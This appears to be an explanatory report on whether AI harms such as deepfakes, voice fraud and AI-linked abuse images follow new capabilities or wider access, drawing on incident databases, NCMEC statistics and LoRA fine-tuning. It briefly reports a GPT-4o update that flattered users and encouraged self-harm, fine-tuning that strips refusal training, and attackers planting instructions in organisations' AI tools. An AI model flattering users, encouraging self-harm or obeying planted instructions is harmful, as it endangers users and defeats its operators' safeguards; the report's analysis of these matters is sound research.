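# Do AI Harms Follow New Capabilities or Wider Access?

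## Capability, access and how to tell their effects apart

Harms that involve artificial intelligence (AI), such as fraud with cloned voices or sexual images made from ordinary photographs, do not always become common as soon as they become possible. A harm may become common because a new system can do something that no earlier system did well enough to be useful, or because an existing ability became cheap, easy to use and available to many more people. Testing models before release is the natural precaution if new abilities drive a harm, but limits on who can use a model, and for what, may matter more if the cause is wider access.

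A capability jump happens when any AI system first becomes able to do a task well enough to be useful for a given harm, even if only a dozen people in one laboratory can use it. An access jump is a sudden rise in the number of people who can use an existing capability, because it becomes cheaper, needs less skill, is refused less often, is released with open weights or is added to a popular product. Either may come before a wave of harm, which is a sustained rise in the number of harmful events of one kind. A first case does not count as a wave, and neither does a rise in reporting alone, though the two kinds of rise are hard to separate because most counts of AI harm are counts of reports. The binding constraint on a harm is the missing condition that holds it back at a given time. Once that condition is met, the harm can grow, whereas easing some other condition has little effect.

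In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues (2018) drew a similar distinction between the expansion of existing threats and the introduction of new ones. Their main example of expansion was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes personal messages while posing as someone the victim knows. Each target took skilled research, and automation would let more people attempt the crime, more often, and against victims who had not been worth the effort. Their example of a new threat was voice imitation, because most people cannot mimic another person's voice convincingly and software was becoming able to. Their scheme sorts threats by what humans can do unaided, so it does not quite match the distinction between capability and access. The first program to write a spear phishing message as well as a practised fraudster would be a capability jump in AI, but their scheme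 would class it as the expansion of an existing threat.

### The parts of access

A model can be public even though most people are unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a system's components from access to them, meaning the practical conditions for using them. It groups those conditions into resourcing (computers and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill and eligibility rules) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in the user's language or medium). For tracing harms, it is more useful to split access into price, hardware, skill, refusals and distribution, because different people can change these at different times.

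For a casual user, a paid AI service can be far more accessible than a model that is free to download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B language model was free to download, but Solaiman and colleagues calculated that, at early-2025 prices, running it on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed processors worth about $256,000. Yet anyone with an account could use DeepSeek v3 on the company's own servers for $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output and at most 27 cents per million tokens of input. For the same amounts with GPT-4, OpenAI charged $30 for output and $10 for input.

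The skill a user needs depends largely on the interface. Downloaded weights are useless to someone who cannot set up the software to run them, while a chat window or a one-button app requires no such knowledge, whatever the user's purpose. Refusals are the ways a provider turns people away, including training a model to decline some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning users by age or country. Distribution concerns where people come across the tool. Solaiman and colleagues list channels ranging from developers' websites and model-hosting platforms to USB sticks and QR codes. A feature in an app that people already have on their phones reaches many who would never have looked for it.

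How effective a refusal is depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run and alter them on their own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of seven positions, from closed to open. The first is models that outsiders cannot use at all. The next three are models that people can use only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, models that other software can call over a programming interface, and hosted models that customers can also fine-tune. The fifth is models with downloadable weights. The last two also include the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

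Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples to give it a new skill, style or subject. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that hosting does not fully prevent this, because some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and their safeguards can also fail. They warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

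A sharper difference between hosted and open-weight models is whether the developer can withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because users can keep running the copies they already have. They can also switch off the filters that come with the model.

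Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These gaps are one measure of lead time, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which others can prepare defences.

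### From development to impact

Either kind of jump leads to harm only through later steps. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Spear phishing again illustrates the chain. A developer builds a model that can write convincing messages (development), and the model becomes available to various users (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write messages to a company's staff (use). Someone falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files (initial harm). If the company makes arms, the criminal may sell the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people may die as a result (impact). The chain also covers accidents, where someone without malicious intent uses a system in a way that carries a worrying chance of unintended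 damage.

A capability jump occurs at the development link and an access jump at the diffusion link, while a wave of harm appears two or three links later. Bernardi and colleagues list measures that act late in the chain: making misuse harder, training staff to spot fraudulent messages, and limiting the damage after an intrusion. A wave could therefore begin because a defence failed, with no recent change in capability or access. A capability could also spread widely but cause little harm because defences held. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) had earlier described a similar "Misuse Chain" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They stress that any intervention along the chain also prevents some legitimate use, and argue that restricting capabilities becomes easier to justify as the potential harm grows and the later links become harder to defend.

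Development and diffusion are also less separate than the chain makes them look, because the same technical progress drives both. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a small formal model. Let *p* be a model's performance on some direct measure, such as accuracy on a test set, and *i* the money spent on computing power to train it. Then

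*p* = *f*(*i*),

where the function *f* reflects how much computation a dollar buys and how well current algorithms turn computation into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so *f* rises over time. Anyone who wants a fixed level of performance can reach it with less money, which brings that level within reach of more actors. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Anyone who spends a fixed sum gets a better model than before, and this is the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect is the curve's shift to the left and the performance effect its shift upwards. It is one curve and one improvement. The size of the movement can be large: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

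Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) introduced both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, where they applied them to training data rather than money. Pilz and colleagues add the order in which different groups would gain a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. As *f* improves, the largest investors cross the threshold first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. By then the largest investors are well past it and may have found another capability. If better performance stops being useful above some ceiling, the leaders' advantage shrinks while access continues to widen.

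The framework is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the slope of the curves. They first assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves, then relax that assumption. For most misuse, this change matters more than the rest of the framework, because few people who misuse a model will have trained one from scratch, and the others download it or open an app. The access effect works through gradually falling costs, but access can also jump in an afternoon, when a company publishes weights that cost millions of dollars to produce.

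### A worked illustration

A simple formula makes the interaction of the two easier to see. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, with no claim to estimate any real harm:

harmful successes = *N* × *a* × *s*

*N* is the number of people willing to do the harmful act, set at 10,000 throughout. *a* is the share of them for whom the tool is cheap enough, easy enough to use and not too restricted. Each person with access makes one attempt. *s* is the chance that an attempt works, and it stays near zero until the tool passes a performance threshold.

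| Situation | *a* | *s* | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool works | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability jump: a tool works half the time, for a few specialists | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Access jump: the same tool reaches a fifth of those willing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| The tool improves | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1,800 |

Subtraction can't give a stable figure for how much of the rise from 5 to 1,800 is due to access, because the result depends on which change comes first. In the table's order, wider access adds 995 successes and the better tool then adds 800, so access accounts for 55% of the rise. If the tool improves first, it raises the count from 5 to 9, and wider access then raises it from 9 to 1,800, so access accounts for nearly all of the rise.

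Logarithms remove the dependence on order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The total rose by a factor of 360. Access grew 200-fold and the success rate 1.8-fold, and 200 × 1.8 = 360. In natural logarithms,

ln 360 = ln 200 + ln 1.8, or 5.89 ≈ 5.30 + 0.59.

Access accounts for 5.30 of 5.89, which is 90% of the proportional rise, and capability for the other 10%.

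No such division exists for the step from 0 to 5, because zero has no logarithm and 5 cannot be divided by 0. Researchers often add a small constant before taking logarithms, but *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) explains that this changes the quantity under study and makes it depend on the units of the outcome. Adding 1 to each count gives the step from 0 to 5 a size of 1.79, while adding 0.01 gives it a size of 6.22, more than the whole of the later rise. Chen and Roth (2022) prove more generally, in *Logs with zeros?*, that an average effect that remains well defined when outcomes include zeros must lack at least one of three desirable properties, one of which is that it does not depend on units. A researcher can still specify how much a move from zero to one is worth relative to a given percentage rise, but that is a value judgement the data cannot settle.

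The arithmetic is realistic about the first cases of a harm, which depend on capability. While *s* is zero, raising *a* from 0.001 to 0.2 produces no harm, because the tool does not work for anyone who has it. Once *s* reaches 0.5, even a perfect tool could only double the harm, while *a* could still grow a thousandfold. The formula favours access in this way because *s* is a probability and cannot exceed one, so the 90% is not a finding about AI.

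A more serious attempt along the same lines gives a less one-sided answer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Cybersecurity experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how AI at various levels of ability would change these factors. They estimated that the AI of the time raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors was the key one across them. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Still, the results give reason to doubt that access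 always matters most once a tool works, and they suggest that the factors tied to access are the least well understood.

*N* and *s* also depend on more than the technology. Brundage and colleagues expected that anonymity and psychological distance from the victim would make more people willing to attack, which would raise *N*. Tucker and colleagues note that defenders gain from wider access too, so *s* may fall even if the tool's capability stays the same.

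Some changes move *a* and *s* together. If an image generator begins to follow plain instructions reliably, people without skill can use it, and a larger share of attempts succeeds. Tucker and colleagues give another example in deepfakes, fabricated footage of real people. They cite a method that needed as few as 32 frames of video, which would be much more disruptive than one that needed thousands of hours. It is easier to use, and it also works on people who have never been filmed at length. The definition of a capability jump partly separates the two effects. If an expert could already have got the same result from the earlier system, the change is mainly one of access. By that rule, following plain instructions is mostly a change in access, while the 32-frame method is a new capability against private individuals and only easier access against film stars.

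### Three tests

Real cases do not come with values for *a* and *s*. The record usually contains dates, counts of uneven quality and some information about who could use what. There are three ways to use this evidence.

The timing test checks whether harm rises after a capability is first demonstrated or only after it is released. A rise soon after the demonstration, while few people have the tool, supports the capability explanation, since it would mean that a handful of able users was enough. That is plausible for intrusions by a state's hackers but much less so for schoolyard harassment. A long flat stretch followed by a rise after a release, a price cut or a new app supports the access explanation. The test fails when the release is also the first version that works reliably, because a rise on that date fits both explanations. A polished demonstration can also mislead if the system succeeded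 only once in fifty tries.

The comparison test requires two systems with about equal ability but unequal access, such as a hosted image model with strict filters and an open-weight model that produces images of similar quality. More harm from the more accessible system favours access as the explanation. Similar amounts from both would suggest that the harm depends on capability and that determined users get past restrictions. Dividing the number of harmful events by users, requests or hours of use gives a rate for each system. If the rates match and only the totals differ, access is increasing harm through greater use. A higher rate on one system points to weaker refusals or to users who chose it because it refuses less. In the second case, some of the harm would have occurred elsewhere anyway.

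Another way to separate the two effects is to hold access roughly equal and compare uses in which the models differ in ability. Kapoor and colleagues came close to this in early 2024, when they assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. They judged this risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models could depict specific people, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and needed little skill once somebody had shared a fine-tuned version. They judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, and knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Since anyone could download weights for either purpose, the contrast is consistent with access multiplying a harm only after the capability exists, although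 Kapoor and colleagues also gave weight to the better defences available in computer security. Their judgement on software flaws applies to the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

The withdrawal test checks whether harm falls when access narrows and capability stays the same, for example when a provider starts charging for a feature, adds refusals or closes accounts. It is the most telling of the three tests because the model does not change. A prompt fall in harm supports the access explanation. If harm continues, the capability explanation becomes somewhat more plausible, but only after one has checked that users did not simply move to an equivalent tool, in which case access never really narrowed. The test is seldom clean for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. Hosting platforms can stop listing a model, which in Bengio and colleagues'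 view is a significant barrier for many casual misusers but leaves motivated ones with copies stored or shared elsewhere. A fall in harm after such a removal would therefore be evidence about casual users, and if harm did not fall, that would not show that access had been unimportant when the harm began.

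## How AI harms are counted and where the counts mislead

The timing, comparison and withdrawal tests are only as reliable as the counts of harmful events they use. The number of reports can rise because AI is harming more people, but also because more victims come forward or one large company changes what it sends to a hotline.

### How an event enters a record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies mainly on news stories, though anyone can submit a case. It accepts cases in which an AI system may have played a part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports about the same event. Its definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury, a breach of rights or damage to property. A driverless car that narrowly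 misses a cyclist could therefore be an incident in the first collection and only a hazard in the second. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds no settled answer to the more basic question of whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people through one model, is one incident or many.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the two collections with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They screened the OECD's records for actual harm and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Following the AI Incident Database, they counted an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits as a single incident. Under that rule, an app that turns ordinary photographs into sexual images can count as one incident whether it has a hundred users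 or a million.

Dates are another weakness. Allmendinger and colleagues had no date for the start of the harm in 865 of the 1,901 incidents they studied most closely, so they used the date under which the database listed the case. An error of a few months can reverse the result of a timing test.

Hotline counts differ because the law requires some organisations to report. US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services must tell the CyberTipline, created by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies sent it 21.2 million reports in 2025 and the public about 170,000, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of them, so the national total can change when one company adopts new scanning software. A new law can change it too.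 The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and in 2025 reports of trafficking rose by 323% and of enticement by 158%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the Act. Police and fraud statistics, such as the FBI's, can also mislead because victims may not realise AI was involved.

AI providers also publish threat reports about misuse they have found on their own services. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers filter requests and answers in real time, re-examine flagged ones with slower classifiers, and periodically run further checks on stored logs. A provider that improves its classifiers will find more misuse even if its customers' behavior hasn't changed. These reports also cover hosted models more than open-weight ones, regardless of where most misuse occurs.

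Security companies count attacks from the victim's side. CrowdStrike, for instance, reported an 89% rise in a year in attacks by adversaries who use AI. But that number would grow if established attackers took up AI, even if they attacked no more often than before.

### The AI Index series

The best-known yearly totals come from the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites these totals as evidence that documented harm is accelerating. It also describes them as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of grave cases. The totals are probably too low, but they would still exaggerate how fast harm has grown if a rising share of incidents reaches the databases.

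The formula for harmful successes (willing people × access × success rate) needs a fourth factor here:

recorded incidents = *N* × *a* × *s* × *r*

where *r* is the share of harmful events that enter the record. The Index total grew 2.4-fold in two years. If the other factors stayed the same, access could have grown 2.4-fold, or the success rate could have, or *r* could have risen from, say, 10% to 24%. A single total for each year fits all of these. It also adds together harms as different as car crashes and cloned voices, for which the factors need not have moved in the same direction.

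A sudden widening of access is especially easy to miss in yearly totals. If an app becomes free and its victims multiply a hundredfold, the database may still hold one entry for the app. The totals also lack the details that each entry would need to separate the effects of capability from those of access: which system was used, when any system could first do the task, and how the person responsible got access to the system.

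### NCMEC's "generative AI" reports

In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Taken at face value, these totals would mean that AI-made abuse images increased about 300-fold in two years.

Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data on which it planned to train its models. The software compared each file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images of real children, and each apparent match produced a report. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It also said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of the files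 were probably not abuse material. NCMEC found no information in the reports that the police could act on.

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain. NCMEC sorts them as follows:

| Reports connected with generative AI in 2025, excluding Amazon | Number |
|---|---|
| Role of AI unclear | more than 200,000 |
| User engaged with or altered an abuse file using AI, with no text prompt | more than 145,000 |
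| User tried to generate material by uploading a file and writing a prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Company found abuse material in training data | more than 12,000 |
| User generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

These figures add up to about 397,000. NCMEC originally counted 133,000 unclear reports, which left about 70,000 of the 400,000 unexplained. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* raised the count to 200,000 without giving a reason. The AI's role is therefore unknown in half of the reports outside Amazon.

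About 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports, less than 0.5%, fall in the category closest to what most readers would understand by "AI-generated abuse images". NCMEC's annual report uses a wider figure of 182,000 for offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. That figure is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 attempts and the 145,000 cases without a text prompt. The cases without a text prompt make up four-fifths of the total, and their category covers both altering an abuse file and merely engaging with one.

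The figure of 7,000 does not capture the full problem, because companies also fail to label much AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had marked just over 11,000. One report can contain many files, so these numbers are not comparable with the counts of reports, but they suggest that companies miss most of the AI-generated material they pass on. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children directly victimised with such material in 2024 and 2025, often by offenders who had access to them in daily life.

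Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wrote to NCMEC in January 2026, when Bloomberg revealed the source of Amazon's reports. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traced the confusion to a checkbox on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI". The technical instructions reserve it for files whose content a company believes to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for known material in training data, for text requests and for old images uploaded to a chatbot. NCMEC had known this since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed its staff.

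By then the confusion had reached the press and the Senate. In July 2025 a *New York Times* article cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year. Its headline was about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, or 78%. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the public record and to replace the checkbox with more specific options.

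NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system to allow more detail, which it expected to take several years. It added that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to report, so a better form will not help if they leave it blank. Amazon's reports had not included the file or even its hash, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. A better form would have let Amazon explain its reports, but Amazon could also have done so in the existing free-text box.

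However, Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding that there had never been a massive increase and that reports of AI-generated material were very low in volume. Companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, more than all companies sent in 2024. NCMEC later put the full-year number from companies other than Amazon at 400,000. AI-related reports rose steeply, but it is unknown how much of the rise reflects newly generated images.

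The earlier years are also an uncertain baseline, because NCMEC has not published the same breakdown for 2023 or 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. If most of them had the box ticked, they would make up nearly half of that year's 67,000 such reports, and removing Amazon from only the 2025 count would understate the growth.

In November 2026 the child-safety institute Childlight announced that AI-linked child sexual abuse reports had risen by more than 8,400% in two years, the figure in the headline of IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explains that Childlight compared NCMEC's count of 4,700 for 2023 with its count of 400,000 for 2025, which is 85 times as many. The 2025 count leaves out Amazon's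 1.1 million reports, but because the comparison uses NCMEC's own data, it does not independently confirm NCMEC's trend. Childlight's index covers countries with about 63% of the world's children, whereas this comparison uses only the US hotline. Childlight also cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

The increase from the 4,700 reports of 2023 depends heavily on which 2025 reports are counted. It is about 31,800% with Amazon included, 8,400% without it, 3,800% for the 182,000 reports of possession, generation and attempts, and 49% for the 7,000 reports of generation or possession. The last three comparisons are unsound because each sets a filtered total for 2025 against an unfiltered one for 2023. Better evidence that the material itself is increasing comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, which found more AI-made abuse images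 in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Corrections from public health

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from epidemiologists, who have long worked with late and incomplete counts of disease. It corrects incident data for reporting delay, media attention and exposure, which means how much people use a system.

To correct for reporting delays, researchers use incidents with both an event date and a report date. These show how long reports usually take, which helps estimate how many recent incidents are still missing. If half of all incidents take more than three months to reach a database, ten recorded incidents from three months ago suggest that about twenty occurred. The average delay was 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars, while half of the deepfake incidents after 2021 reached the press within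 about a day.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues handled exposure and attention together in a regression. In simplified form,

ln *E*(*y*) = ln *x* + *α* + *βm*

where *E*(*y*) is the expected number of incidents in a month, *x* is exposure, *m* is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", and *α* and *β* are constants that the data determine. The term ln *x* builds in the assumption that twice as much use produces twice as many incidents. The gap between actual and expected incidents then serves as the measure of excess risk.

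Both adjustments can hide real increases in harm. A wave of deepfake fraud makes people search for "deepfake", so correcting for search volume may remove some of the fraud from the count along with the effect of publicity. Dividing by exposure shows whether each use has become more dangerous, but it also removes the effect of growth in use, which is how wider access does most of its damage. Comparing capability with access therefore requires both the total and the rate.

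Measuring exposure is harder still. Official records show how many miles self-driving cars have driven in California, but nobody counts how often deepfake tools are used. Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars that users had given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars reflect programmers' interest but miss people who use a phone app or a website, which is how a tool reaches the general public.

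California also requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which gave Abraham and colleagues a rare chance to check a news-based record against a mandatory one. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly counts in the AI Incident Database barely followed the official ones. The correlation was 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay raised it only to 0.20. When they sorted the months of each series into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some mismatch is expected because companies must report even minor collisions, which seldom make the news. But a news-based count that cannot follow collisions in one closely regulated industry is unlikely to do better with anonymous fraud.

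Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the corrections moved the break back to March 2022. They link this break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Both came out in 2023, which fits the surge in the raw count but cannot explain a break a year earlier. The earlier date could be an artefact of the GitHub measure, because estimated exposure falls as old stars lose weight, making the same few incidents look like higher risk.

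Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts use the corrected data and knowledge of the industry to declare which phase a harm has reached. They do not claim that statistics alone can settle the question. As an example of what happens without such a process, they cite coverage of deepfake-enabled fraud in early 2026. The AI Incident Database called it "a default business model" in a blog post, and four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

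### What 191 misuse cases can establish

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of news reports by Google researchers, provides some of the most direct evidence that AI harms follow wider access. The researchers collected about 200 cases that appeared between January 2023 and March 2024, and kept 191 after removing duplicates and irrelevant items. They recorded the tactics in each case and, where they could, the goal. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used an AI system's ordinary abilities, most often to imitate a real person, rather than attacking the system itself. The most common goals were to sway public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%). Most cases involved easily available features and minimal technical skill.

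The finding is consistent with wide access driving misuse, but the way the cases were found favours that result. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists prefer sensational stories and harms that people can see or hear. A fake recording of a politician makes news, but malicious code disguised with AI may leave no visible trace, and a company that discovers it may keep quiet. The keywords for their manual search also included well-known products such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so cases involving familiar tools were easier to find than those involving obscure or private ones.

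If nine in ten recorded cases took little skill, but reporters were ten times as likely to hear of such a case as of a skilled one, the two kinds would actually be about equally common. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the study cannot show that most misuse was unskilled. It does show, despite selection bias, that unskilled misuse was widespread and varied by early 2024. But it has no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show how much of that misuse was new.

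Marchal and colleagues found only two cases outside research of attacks on AI systems themselves, and both had fairly benign aims. One protected artists' work from unauthorised copying, and the other offered an uncensored chatbot. But CrowdStrike later reported, according to Williams and Scurrell, that in 2025 alone attackers had planted malicious instructions in the AI tools of more than ninety organisations. Such attacks may have become more common as companies connected AI to their internal systems, or a security firm may simply see intrusions that newspapers never report.

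The much larger collection that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled does not resolve the matter, because they classified incidents by the kind of harm, the victim and the company responsible, but not by the user's skill. It does show that the blind spot persists, since AI companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings to US financial regulators, which must disclose important risks to investors, add little. For half of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to filings, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

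## Open image and video models

Image generators offer something close to a natural comparison of capability and access, because two systems of roughly similar ability came out in 2022 with opposite release terms. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers and at first admitted users from a waiting list. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Video generators followed a similar pattern about two years later, and by then a hotline was counting the abuse material people made with them.

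Both 2022 systems are diffusion models. In training, such a model learns to remove noise that developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's written description. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) credits this method with a large gain in quality between OpenAI's first DALL-E (2021) and DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion and several other competitors also used diffusion.

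### What published weights change

Once an image model's weights are public, its developer can no longer refuse requests, watch what people make or enforce a filter. Some offenders seem to care about being watched at least as much as about being refused. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes dark web forums where people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material warn each other against hosted tools, because the provider's records might identify them. Some of these forums ban members who try to use hosted tools. The IWF also estimates that open models are several months behind hosted ones in sophistication, so these offenders are choosing weaker tools. Their choice is good evidence for the access explanation, at least for people with this much to fear from the police.

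Removing the filters doesn't make a model good at depicting a particular person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites tests in which Stable Diffusion models readily produced sexual images from plain requests but were less effective at depicting specific named people. Private individuals are harder still to depict, because their images probably weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning solves this problem, and a technique that Microsoft researchers devised for language models made it possible with little computing power.

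### Low-rank adaptation

A neural network stores most of its weights in large matrices, or tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in every table. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original tables alone and training a small correction to each. The name is short for low-rank adaptation. If *W* is one of the original matrices, the adapted version is

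*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product has the same shape as *W* and can be added to it. The rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Training changes only *B* and *A*.

This saving limits what *BA* can be, since each of its columns must be a mixture of the same *r* columns of *B*. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only corrections of this restricted kind. They tested the idea on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, even for matrices with 12,288 rows.

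A full correction to *W* contains *d* × *k* numbers, whereas *B* and *A* together contain *r* × (*d* + *k*). With the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), where *d* and *k* are about 4,096 and *r* is 8, the counts for one matrix are:

| | Numbers to train |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 65,536 |

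LoRA trains one number for every 256 in the full matrix. The reduction is larger if some matrices get no correction. Hu and colleagues cut GPT-3's trainable parameters about 10,000-fold by using a rank of 4 and correcting only two kinds of matrix.

The cost of the hardware falls much less, because training still requires the whole original model in memory. The memory needed for GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, roughly a factor of three. The file storing the result shrank far more, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The smaller file size may matter more for the spread of image models, because someone who already has Stable Diffusion can add a new face or style by downloading one small file, and whoever trained it can post it almost anywhere.

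Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning, and sometimes better, so an expert with enough hardware could already have got much the same result without it. By the rule for separating capability jumps from access jumps, LoRA is close to a pure access jump, because it let people use an existing ability with less hardware and made it much easier to share.

### Dating the first abuse

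Fake sexual images of real people are older than DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Reddit banned its forum for deepfakes in 2018. Members of such communities used face-swapping programs such as DeepFaceLab, which put one person's face onto another's body in existing footage. According to Cui and colleagues, these programs took considerable expertise to use, so a small number of skilled producers made most of the material, and their targets were mainly famous women. AI was therefore already good enough for this kind of harm four years before anyone could download Stable Diffusion. The new models could generate an entire scene from a description, without existing footage.

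Signs of abuse appeared soon after the open model's release. Civitai, a website where people share image models, launched in November 2022, three months after the release of Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues found that a user posted the first model version tagged "Celebrity" there that month. Analysts at the hotline first noticed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in spring 2023, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They had begun to monitor AI only early that year, so the date may reflect when they started looking more than when the images first appeared. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives 51 reports containing such images for 2023 and 245 for 2024. A report usually concerns one web address and can cover many images.

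These dates follow the release of the weights, as the access explanation predicts. But DALL-E 2 launched only months before the weights were released, and monitoring that began in 2023 cannot separate the effects of two launches in 2022. Hawkins and colleagues cite an 87% rise in sexual deepfake images between 2022 and 2023, but without the growth rate for earlier years, that figure cannot show that Stable Diffusion changed the trend.

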